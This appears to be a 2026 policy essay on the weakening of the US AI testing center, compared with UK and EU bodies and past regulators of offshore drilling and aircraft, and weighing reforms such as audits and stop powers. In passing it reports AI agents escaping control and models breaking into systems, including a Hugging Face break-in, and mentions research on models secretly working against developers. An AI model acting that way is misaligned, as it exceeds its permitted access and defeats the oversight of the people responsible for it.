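CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) announced during the AI Safety Summit in Britain that November. Its job was to help develop standards for testing AI models and to work with similar institutes abroad. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, President Biden had it created to support duties he had assigned to the department. He had assigned them by executive order, which a later president can revoke unilaterally, and President Trump did so on his first day back in office in January 2025.

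The institute continued after the order ended but soon lost its leaders. According to Fortune (2025), by 20 February its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure, NIST's director had already left, and there were reports of firings.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would keep its voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but would also serve as industry's main contact in government and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries.

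The center's work changed less than its name. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wants to make the center permanent, said in January 2026 that it had "many of the same functions" under both presidents, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Its annual appropriation stayed the same.

The larger losses came in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns within days of his arrival, while it was feuding with Anthropic, his former employer. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, soon took over, according to MeriTalk.

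On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for testing before release. Six days later the announcement was gone from the department's website, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported. White House officials had told the center to take it down while they finished an executive order on model testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Trump signed the order on 2 June. It asks companies to voluntarily submit advanced models up to 30 days before giving them to other partners.

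Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then told the center to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. By early August the White House had met its deadline for the new testing framework, though it kept the contents secret (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). In November the center was still not publishing its assessments.

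News of Fall's resignation came on 20 July, the day before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, a Commerce official said the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary, and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In November the center still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was doing the job as well as his own.

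In September, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The Associated Press notes that his administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. In October, he put four officials in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The center also added "Super Intelligence" to its name, becoming CAISSI.

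The White House also planned to bring three of the center's senior officials under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. An official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. By November the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

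### Was feedback responsible?

None of the four loops that could drive a decline explains much of this. The budget did not shrink. The center lost people, but the White House forced out one director, and there is no evidence that overwork drove away the other. Security officials stopped the public reports, but this deprived outsiders of information more than it deprived the center, which kept testing models internally.

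Lobbying is an even weaker explanation, because OpenAI pressed officials to preserve the center's power and publicly called in June for it to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI may have had mixed motives, since a civilian tester with no power to block a release is less threatening to a developer than security officials who might delay one. David Sacks and other White House advisers did push the other way, warning that overzealous testing could slow deployment. But the Hindustan Times article mainly describes a struggle inside the government over who should evaluate models.

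The center was easier to push aside because it was small and had no statute, and a national security memo in June omitted it from a passage on AI threats. The lack of a director may also have worsened the coordination problems that the White House later cited as its reason for taking over. However, the White House was already becoming involved before the post was vacant, since Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months before October, well before Fall resigned.

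The center's access to models has probably grown while its independence and its value to the public have fallen, and a theory that treats capacity as one quantity would not capture both changes. Under Biden, the center had relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The May agreements added three more companies, and the June order invited every developer of advanced models to submit them before release.

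### Has the center begun to recover?

Congress was paying attention before September. On 10 August, 19 House members asked for open hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, citing break-ins by both companies' models that summer (MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*). Members had also begun to ask why the center's reports had stopped.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic the next month brought the subject to a much wider public. Trump then made a series of policy changes, according to the Associated Press. It is unclear how much Coxon's warning contributed to them, because it came after two months of news about AI agents escaping control. The changes mostly gave power to the White House and security officials, so public alarm did not automatically strengthen the testing center.

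In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, tried to change that by asking the administration to give the center more experts and a wider mandate, including standards for the security of test environments (Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They also wanted universities and independent researchers to test models. AI companies and the evaluators they choose now do almost all of this testing.

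The November elections made Congress more likely to press the matter. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). House members from both parties have also formed an AI safety caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond.

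These majorities fall short of the 60 votes that most Senate bills need and the two-thirds needed to override a veto. But they are enough to issue subpoenas, which could matter more at first because the executive branch has been withholding information. In October the senior Democrat on the House science committee, Zoe Lofgren, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026)). Her complaint was about the department as a whole, not the AI center specifically. As a minority member, she could only request information, but her party will control the committee from January.

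Like voters and members of Congress, the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project has sought information. It sued for records about the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. In November, the White House still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

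The administration has meanwhile started to set target dates for its safety pact. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). This may improve oversight of the companies without adding any testers to CAISSI. As of early December, there was no public sign that the center had regained its freedom to publish or found a permanent director, so its recovery was limited to political support that it had not yet turned into capacity.

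### Why did Britain's institute do better?

An oversight body can survive a change of government. Britain's Conservatives founded the AI Safety Institute eight months before they lost power to Labour in July 2024. The new government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, four months before the American institute also dropped "Safety". But ministers kept funding the British institute, and in October 2026 they promised it more money.

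The institute's ties to the rest of government may explain part of the difference. Transformer reports that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that its interim director, appointed in September 2025, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre. When security officials became more worried about AI, those in Britain were already working with the institute, whereas those in Washington treated the testing center as a rival.

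The institute's successes may also have helped it grow. It found flaws in leading models and developers publicly credited it, which makes it easier to ask for money and recruit. That would be a self-reinforcing rise, the opposite of the decline in the theory. But the only evidence is that growth followed these successes, and the latest funding also followed a summer of AI incidents. The growth is clearer in funding than in staffing, because published staff counts show no increase. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but the institute still has no power to compel them.

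### The EU's delays and new powers

European oversight became stronger in some ways and weaker in others during the same summer. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers and announced more staff, but a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Help Net Security reports that these rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Those dates are 16 months and a year later than the original ones.

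A lack of capacity contributed to these delays. When the European Commission proposed them in November 2025, it noted that technical standards were late and that some countries had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce the rules. Weak preparation therefore delayed legal authority, which is one step in a feedback loop. The cycle need not repeat, because the new dates are fixed and give governments time to prepare. If governments are just as unprepared in 2027 and win a second delay, the evidence for a loop will be much stronger.

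The same package added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission was already investigating X over such images. Scandal seems to have led to stricter rules on this subject, while worries about readiness and cost led to looser rules elsewhere. The delays affect frontier developers less than most companies because the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

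### Offshore drilling before and after Deepwater Horizon

Until 2010 the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, both collected the government's oil and gas revenue and regulated safety on offshore rigs. On 20 April that year an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. President Obama appointed a national commission to investigate.

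*Deep Water* (2011) describes an offshore drilling regulator that had fallen behind its industry. The agency's budget reached its lowest point in 1996, just as companies were moving into deeper and more dangerous waters. Senior officials also shifted their attention from safety to revenue. A 2010 Interior Department review found about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or 54 facilities per inspector, compared with about five per inspector on the Pacific coast.

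The agency also relied on the industry for rules. It adopted dozens of technical standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbied for the industry. In 1991 the agency suggested requiring every operator to have a safety management system, but companies preferred a voluntary approach, and the requirement came only in October 2010, after the spill. The maximum fine was $35,000 a day for each violation, while a rig like Deepwater Horizon cost roughly $1 million a day to run. The fine, *F* in the deterrence formula, was so small that more inspectors alone would have achieved little.

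Some inspectors had grown close to the companies. The department's inspector general reported in 2010 that staff at a Louisiana office had accepted meals, hunting trips and sports tickets. One inspector visited a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it. The inspector general also found that gift-taking fell sharply after the agency dismissed a senior official for it in 2007. So personal corruption in this office was already declining before the disaster, though the agency's other weaknesses were not.

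The budget and information loops together fit this case best. Years without a major blowout gave Congress little reason to spend more, and the agency had so few specialists that it had to rely on the industry for expertise. The spill ended this pattern almost at once. The government halted deepwater drilling for several months, and within a month of the explosion the interior secretary ordered the agency split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. The split took until October 2011, about 17 months after the explosion. Congress also let the department pay engineers more.

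Competence took longer to rebuild. In February 2016 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing deficiencies in its oversight. The bureau issued stricter rules for controlling wells that April. The Trump administration loosened them in 2019, and the Biden administration tightened them again in 2023. There was no comparable spill between those dates, so the later changes resulted more from elections than from accidents.

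### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. In 2009, Boeing joined a system that let it choose and manage these employees itself. Just over 40 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of them, according to the House transportation committee's final report on *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

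The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification work to Boeing as development went on. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, or 32 percent. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. One of the systems involved was new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The House committee found that Boeing had withheld important information about the software from the FAA and pilots.

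Lost skill could explain this pattern. When an agency delegates difficult technical work, its engineers get less practice at it, which makes delegating the next task more attractive. But Congress also wanted more delegation, to speed up approvals, and passed a law encouraging it in October 2018, about three weeks before a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia.

The first crash did not stop the decline. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, bringing the deaths to 346. China, the EU and Canada grounded the plane before the United States did, which probably hastened the FAA's decision.

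The MAX stayed out of American service for 20 months. In December 2020, 21 months after the second crash, Congress passed a law requiring FAA approval of each Boeing employee who acts on the agency's behalf. The law also limited the FAA's ability to delegate approval of critical design features until it had reviewed the assumptions behind them. The FAA had already taken back approval of each finished MAX for flight.

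In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed Boeing's factory practices but also cited ineffective FAA oversight. The reforms had focused on how the agency approved designs, but this fault arose in manufacturing. The FAA capped Boeing's production and sent more inspectors to its factories. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume giving some of the final approvals it had lost the authority to give, so the FAA was again delegating more to the company about six years after the crashes.

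### Spiral, disaster or election?

| Body | Feedback that best fits | What stopped the decline | How long it took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US offshore drilling regulator | Too little money led to reliance on industry expertise | An explosion and spill | 14 years from the budget low to the spill; 17 months to reorganise |
| FAA | Delegation reduced skill, which encouraged delegation | Two crashes and foreign groundings | About nine years to the first crash; 21 months from the second to a new law |
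| US AI testing center | Little; a weak legal basis made it easy to sideline | Nothing yet | Almost two years so far |
| UK AISI | Possibly an upward loop | No clear decline | — |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Poor preparation led to later deadlines | New fixed dates, if they hold | Delays of 12 and 16 months |

The two older regulators best fit the explanation that disasters drive swings in capacity. Each had at least one feedback loop that weakened it, but the loops worked slowly and neither regulator lost all its capacity. The US AI center fits the third explanation, a change of government in which feedback played little part. Its decline began within weeks of an inauguration, and the White House or the Commerce Department made most of the decisions that weakened it.

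This record probably makes recovery look more common than it is. Official inquiries usually follow disasters, and disasters bring reform, so a regulator that weakened for decades without a famous accident would leave few documents to study. Some expert bodies disappear for good. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after Republicans took control, and did not revive it when Democrats returned to power. The office advised legislators and did not regulate anyone, but like CAISSI it was small and expert, with few voters to defend it.

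An oversight body can recover without a catastrophe. The Texas thrift regulator regained its strength in a little over two years because other districts lent it staff. The American and British AI institutes have already agreed to share research and testing, which could partly make up for lost capacity at either institute if both governments wanted it to.

If the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 leads to formal reform as quickly as Deepwater Horizon and the MAX crashes did, the reform would arrive between December 2027 and April 2028. That may be optimistic, since the break-in killed nobody and public pressure could fade sooner. Even that wait would be long for frontier AI, where companies release new models every few months.

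## What would keep an oversight body from losing its capacity?

The main 2026 bill to strengthen CAISSI would establish the center in law and double its budget. But it wouldn't have prevented the center's worst losses that year, when the White House removed its director and stopped its public reports. Money, independence and skilled staff each need their own protection. Outside auditors can add to a public body's work, but only if that body has the capacity to check their work.

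### Twenty million dollars or a hundred?

The AI Security and Innovation Act, as amended by the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would authorize $20 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The committee approved the bill unanimously in June, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He withdrew that amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the center needs. Transformer reports that the $20 million matches a ceiling imposed by the House Appropriations Committee, so it isn't an estimate of need either.

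Obernolte argues that the center has too many duties for a $20 million budget and should get $100 million. The bill would have it test American and foreign models, help develop standards and compare American progress with that of rivals such as China. UK AISI, by comparison, has a budget of $88 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the center could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

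Even a larger authorization would not guarantee the money, because it only sets a limit. Congress decides each year how much to provide, and it has provided $10 million for three years in a row. The bill would therefore do little to stop a budget from shrinking when a body looks idle. It also gives the center no power over developers, so extra money would pay for better tests but would not let the center penalize developers.

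Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that no part of Obernolte's AI package had reached the House floor by mid-September and that he hoped for a combined vote in December. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January will have to start again.

### Should developers pay for their own oversight?

Industry fees could make a body less dependent on the annual budget vote. The best-studied example is the FDA, which has charged drug companies for product reviews since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. The agency used the money to hire reviewers and, in return for the fees, accepted target dates for its decisions.

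The median approval time for a standard drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002). Carpenter and colleagues, in *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), attributed the faster approvals to the number of reviewers, and found that it mattered little whether fees or taxes paid for the reviewers.

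Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. But in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), a second team led by Carpenter showed that approvals piled up just before the target dates, and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later, including withdrawals and severe warnings.

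The deadlines look more dangerous than the source of the money, but the two came together because companies wanted faster decisions in return for paying. The FDA negotiates new targets with them every five years. For the first ten years, the agency could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on the market. Fees can steer an agency toward the work that companies want without corrupting any official.

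A further problem for frontier AI is that the funding would come from very few companies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15 percent of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. A Senate investigation later found that the office had identified hundreds of serious problems at the bank but had taken little formal action before the bank failed. If five AI developers funded an oversight body equally, each would supply 20 percent of its revenue.

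A levy set by law as a share of revenue, with no deadlines attached, would avoid much of this. No developer could bargain over it, and it would rise as the industry grew. The cost would be small, since $100 million is 0.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter of 2026. Congress could also adopt a condition it placed on drug fees, which lets the FDA collect them only if its ordinary appropriation stays above a set floor. That makes it harder for legislators to use fees as a reason to withdraw public money.

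Protected funding, such as a levy, shields an oversight body from neglect much better than from a government that wants it to do less. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, gets its money from the Federal Reserve, outside the annual budget. In February 2025 its acting director told the Fed that the bureau needed nothing for the next quarter, and that summer Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

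### A mandate, a fixed term and a duty to publish

A change of government did CAISI the most harm. A mandate in statute addresses this because a president can't repeal a law alone. Obernolte told a hearing that it was unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency, according to MeriTalk.

A statute protects a body's legal existence better than its ability to work. The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 is still in force, but Congress has not funded the office since 1995. H.R. 9363 would expire after five years, so the center's supporters would soon have to win another vote.

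The bill's most useful protection may be a less prominent clause that would include the director in any White House process on AI policy and allow the center to send its assessments straight to the National Security Council. This would have made it harder to give the center only a minor role in the decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

However, the bill does almost nothing to prevent a repeat of the two losses of 2026. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection against removal. The director "may" publish evaluations but doesn't have to, and would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer supplied. An administration could therefore dismiss the next director after four days and halt the reports again without breaking this law.

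A fixed term would make it politically harder to dismiss the head of an oversight body, but probably not by much. Michael Whitaker left as head of the FAA about 15 months into a five-year term, on the day President Trump took office in January 2025. Legal protection against dismissal is also uncertain. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop a president from removing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director at will.

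A duty to publish would be harder to evade, because anyone could notice if a report were missing. It would also restore the information that customers, insurers and investors need to put pressure on developers, much as OSHA's press releases did for unions. But while testing remains voluntary, developers could withhold their models, so the oversight body would also need a right of access to them. Some results would also help attackers, so a reasonable compromise is to publish the date, scope and overall result of every test within a fixed time and keep the methods secret.

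### Would another department protect it?

Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center from the Commerce Department to the Energy, War or State Department, according to Transformer. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning the public about an American product. The Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. H.R. 9363 would allow a study of a smaller move, out of NIST but still within Commerce.

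The history of offshore drilling supports separating safety oversight from industry promotion, but it also shows that reorganization alone achieves little, since auditors still found long-standing deficiencies more than four years after the split. Moving an oversight body can also drive away staff. The thrift regulator lost most of its supervisors when it moved from Little Rock to Dallas. A change of parent department may not require relocating, but a center with 30 to 40 people would struggle to absorb many resignations. Under a security department, the center would probably also publish less. UK AISI's experience suggests that close working ties to security agencies matter more than which department a body belongs to.

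### Special pay and tours of duty

H.R. 9363 would let the center pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president earns, a little under $300,000. UK AISI's ceiling for most staff is about $195,000. Paying 15 people the maximum would cost around $4.4 million, or 22 percent of a $20 million budget, so the limit of 15 seems stricter than the budget requires. Obernolte proposed removing that limit but withdrew this amendment too.

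Special pay narrows the salary gap with industry but doesn't close it. It probably helps most with people who want to do public work but have financial obligations such as a mortgage. Oversight bodies do need help keeping senior staff. The LessWrong essay *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* notes that Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety and a former OpenAI researcher, left at about the same time as its director.

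Short tours of duty cost less and bring in people who know how developers work now, but the oversight body loses experience when they leave. If a tester needs six months to become fully useful, that takes up a quarter of a two-year tour but only an eighth of a four-year one. MeriTalk reports that a Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would widen expert hiring and require audits of temporary fellows. Barring testers from evaluating the models of a recent or future employer would reduce conflicts of interest, but in such a small field it could leave some models with few qualified testers.

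Borrowing staff, which worked quickly for the Texas thrift regulator, may be the most underrated option. H.R. 9363 would allow the center to exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, and those institutes could supply extra staff in an emergency if the governments agreed on terms beforehand.

### Licensed private auditors

The main advantage of private auditors is that they can pay market salaries. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal for regulatory markets, a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each developer must hire one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government withdraws the licence of any regulator that fails to achieve the outcome.

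The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, applies a similar idea to the largest developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier would have access to unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary.

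The act evolved from a June draft, the Great American AI Act, which FedScoop describes in *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The table shows how differently the three texts treat the public body.

| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing testing center | Written into law | Written into law and moved out of NIST | Not mentioned |
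| Money authorized per year | $20m | $100m | None |
| Special pay for experts | Up to 15 people | Yes | None |
| Who licenses private verifiers | Nobody | The center | A new under secretary of commerce |

A government that judges verifiers by whether their clients have catastrophes will be slow to tell good verifiers from bad ones, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a good verifier's clients have a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, and a bad verifier's clients have a 2 percent chance. After ten years, the good verifier has a 90 percent chance of a clean record, and the bad one still has an 82 percent chance. To tell them apart sooner, public officials would have to repeat some of the tests themselves.

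Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier would lose its licence if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness, recommended an adequate remedy and seen the developer ignore it. This rewards honesty, but it could also encourage verifiers to recommend every imaginable precaution to protect their licences.

Who chooses and pays the auditor matters even more. In the Indian pollution experiment, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have to show independence from the industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report on that independence every year, but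 developers would still hire their own verifiers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate institution to accredit and fund evaluators, which is closer to what worked in India.

Ball's private governance differs in that developers could choose whether to join. Private bodies, authorized and supervised by government, would certify developers that met their standards. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, which lowers the developer's own loss, *L*, in the deterrence formula. If *L* fell from $200 million to $150 million, a developer facing no public sanction would cut its safety spending from $69 million to $55 million. The certificate would then have to require at least $14 million of additional safety work to offset the cut.

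### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators work inside a company, so they can examine how it trains models, which UK AISI's testers can't see. The Indian Express quotes Amodei arguing that these evaluators can check "nuts and bolts", meaning whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR had access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

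OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. They will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out the conditions. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

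These terms give outsiders much more than a system card does, and no law required them. But thezvi points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. The rule on employee conversations is the most worrying, because investigators often learn where to look from employees' remarks. Apollo can still follow up on such remarks, but it can't always publish why it was suspicious.

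The comparison with bank examiners also has limits, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and they can call on a regulator with legal powers. An embedded evaluator needs the developer's agreement to stay, so it has the same reason for caution as a public body that tests by invitation. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026)).

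### Do private checks replace public ones?

METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI together have 12 people, equal to at least 30 percent of CAISSI's staff. The public benefits from their expertise without paying for it. But these teams draw on the same small pool of experts as governments do, so private auditing could make it harder for governments to hire.

There are already signs that private checks could be used to excuse weak public oversight. Besides outside audits, the six companies in the White House's safety pact have promised a timetable for technical controls that stop models from entering other systems unexpectedly, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Meanwhile, the government's testing center has stayed sidelined. The center's troubles began before these promises, so this doesn't prove a causal link. But an official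 who wants to keep the center small can now argue that others are already checking the models.

The FRONTIER Act carries the same risk. As the LessWrong essay explains, the new under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for safety frameworks and verifiers, and would also have to license the verifiers and read the incident reports. The bill gives the office no budget or special hiring powers. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's own employees shows how this can go wrong.

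Private auditors are therefore most useful where a public body can repeat a sample of their work and punish bad audits. Congress could protect that public capacity as it did with the drug fees, by allowing licensed verifiers to replace government tests only while the public budget stays above a floor. It could also keep state rules in force as a backup. The FRONTIER Act would instead override rules like those in California, New York and Illinois, removing that backup when the federal office is newest and weakest.

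### Amodei's proposals and the power to stop a model

Amodei's November essay goes further than either bill. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it proposes that government agencies or licensed third parties test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. A qualified agency, perhaps CAISSI, would set capability thresholds that a model could pass only with matching safeguards. States could set stricter rules than federal law, and complying with federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits.

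These powers would fill the largest gap in American oversight, because they apply before harm occurs and reach companies that couldn't pay for a catastrophe. They would also require CAISSI to do far more than it can now. Its staff of a few dozen would have to judge multibillion-dollar training runs by companies that know their own models much better than it does.

Some critics think the plan is too weak. Rep. Greg Casar wants an outright ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Another critic, thezvi, supports mandatory tests but doubts they will have any force unless the law specifies what happens after a bad result.

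Others fear the power would be too strong. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). The Commerce Department's restriction of Mythos and Fable shows that the danger is real. Transformer described the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, whose administration was already hostile to Anthropic.

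That episode also shows that refusing to create a formal power doesn't prevent misuse, because the government used a different power instead. Amodei wants authorities to follow clear procedures when they block a model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has fairly good ones. The commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary decision, or for a renewable 90 days on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, courts could review it, and Congress would receive a copy. Requiring CAISSI's technical opinion to be published with each order would make a political decision easier to recognize.

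The act's fine for ignoring an order, up to $10 million per violation per day, may be too low. If a delay costs Anthropic 5 percent of its revenue, as in the earlier example, each day of waiting costs about $9 million. The maximum fine barely exceeds that, so the criminal penalties for wilful violations would probably do more to make developers comply.

A strong body can also delay useful work, as slow drug reviews did. The acceptable delay depends on the size of the danger. If blocking a model for six weeks costs $400 million and would prevent a $1 billion accident, the block is worthwhile only if the accident is more than 40 percent likely. For a $100 billion catastrophe, a chance above 0.4 percent is enough. Customers also lose from delays, which would raise both thresholds. Officials may still block too often, because the public will blame them for a disaster but rarely notice a benefit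 that came late. Orders that expire unless renewed are a better way to limit this than approval deadlines, which encouraged the FDA to rush.

The last objection is that strict rules favour incumbents. Only the richest developers would need a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act, so the direct burden on start-ups would be small. But amuseonx, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, warns that a shortage of qualified assessors could work like a ban, and that a growing company would face this shortage just as it became a serious competitor. A public body that could do the assessments itself would relieve the shortage.

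Protecting small companies also has a drawback. The under secretary could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but never lower them, even though dangerous models will probably get cheaper to train. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic proposes reviewing such thresholds every year and eventually basing them on what a model can do, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Capability-based thresholds would track the danger more closely, but the oversight body would need enough skilled testers to measure what models can do.
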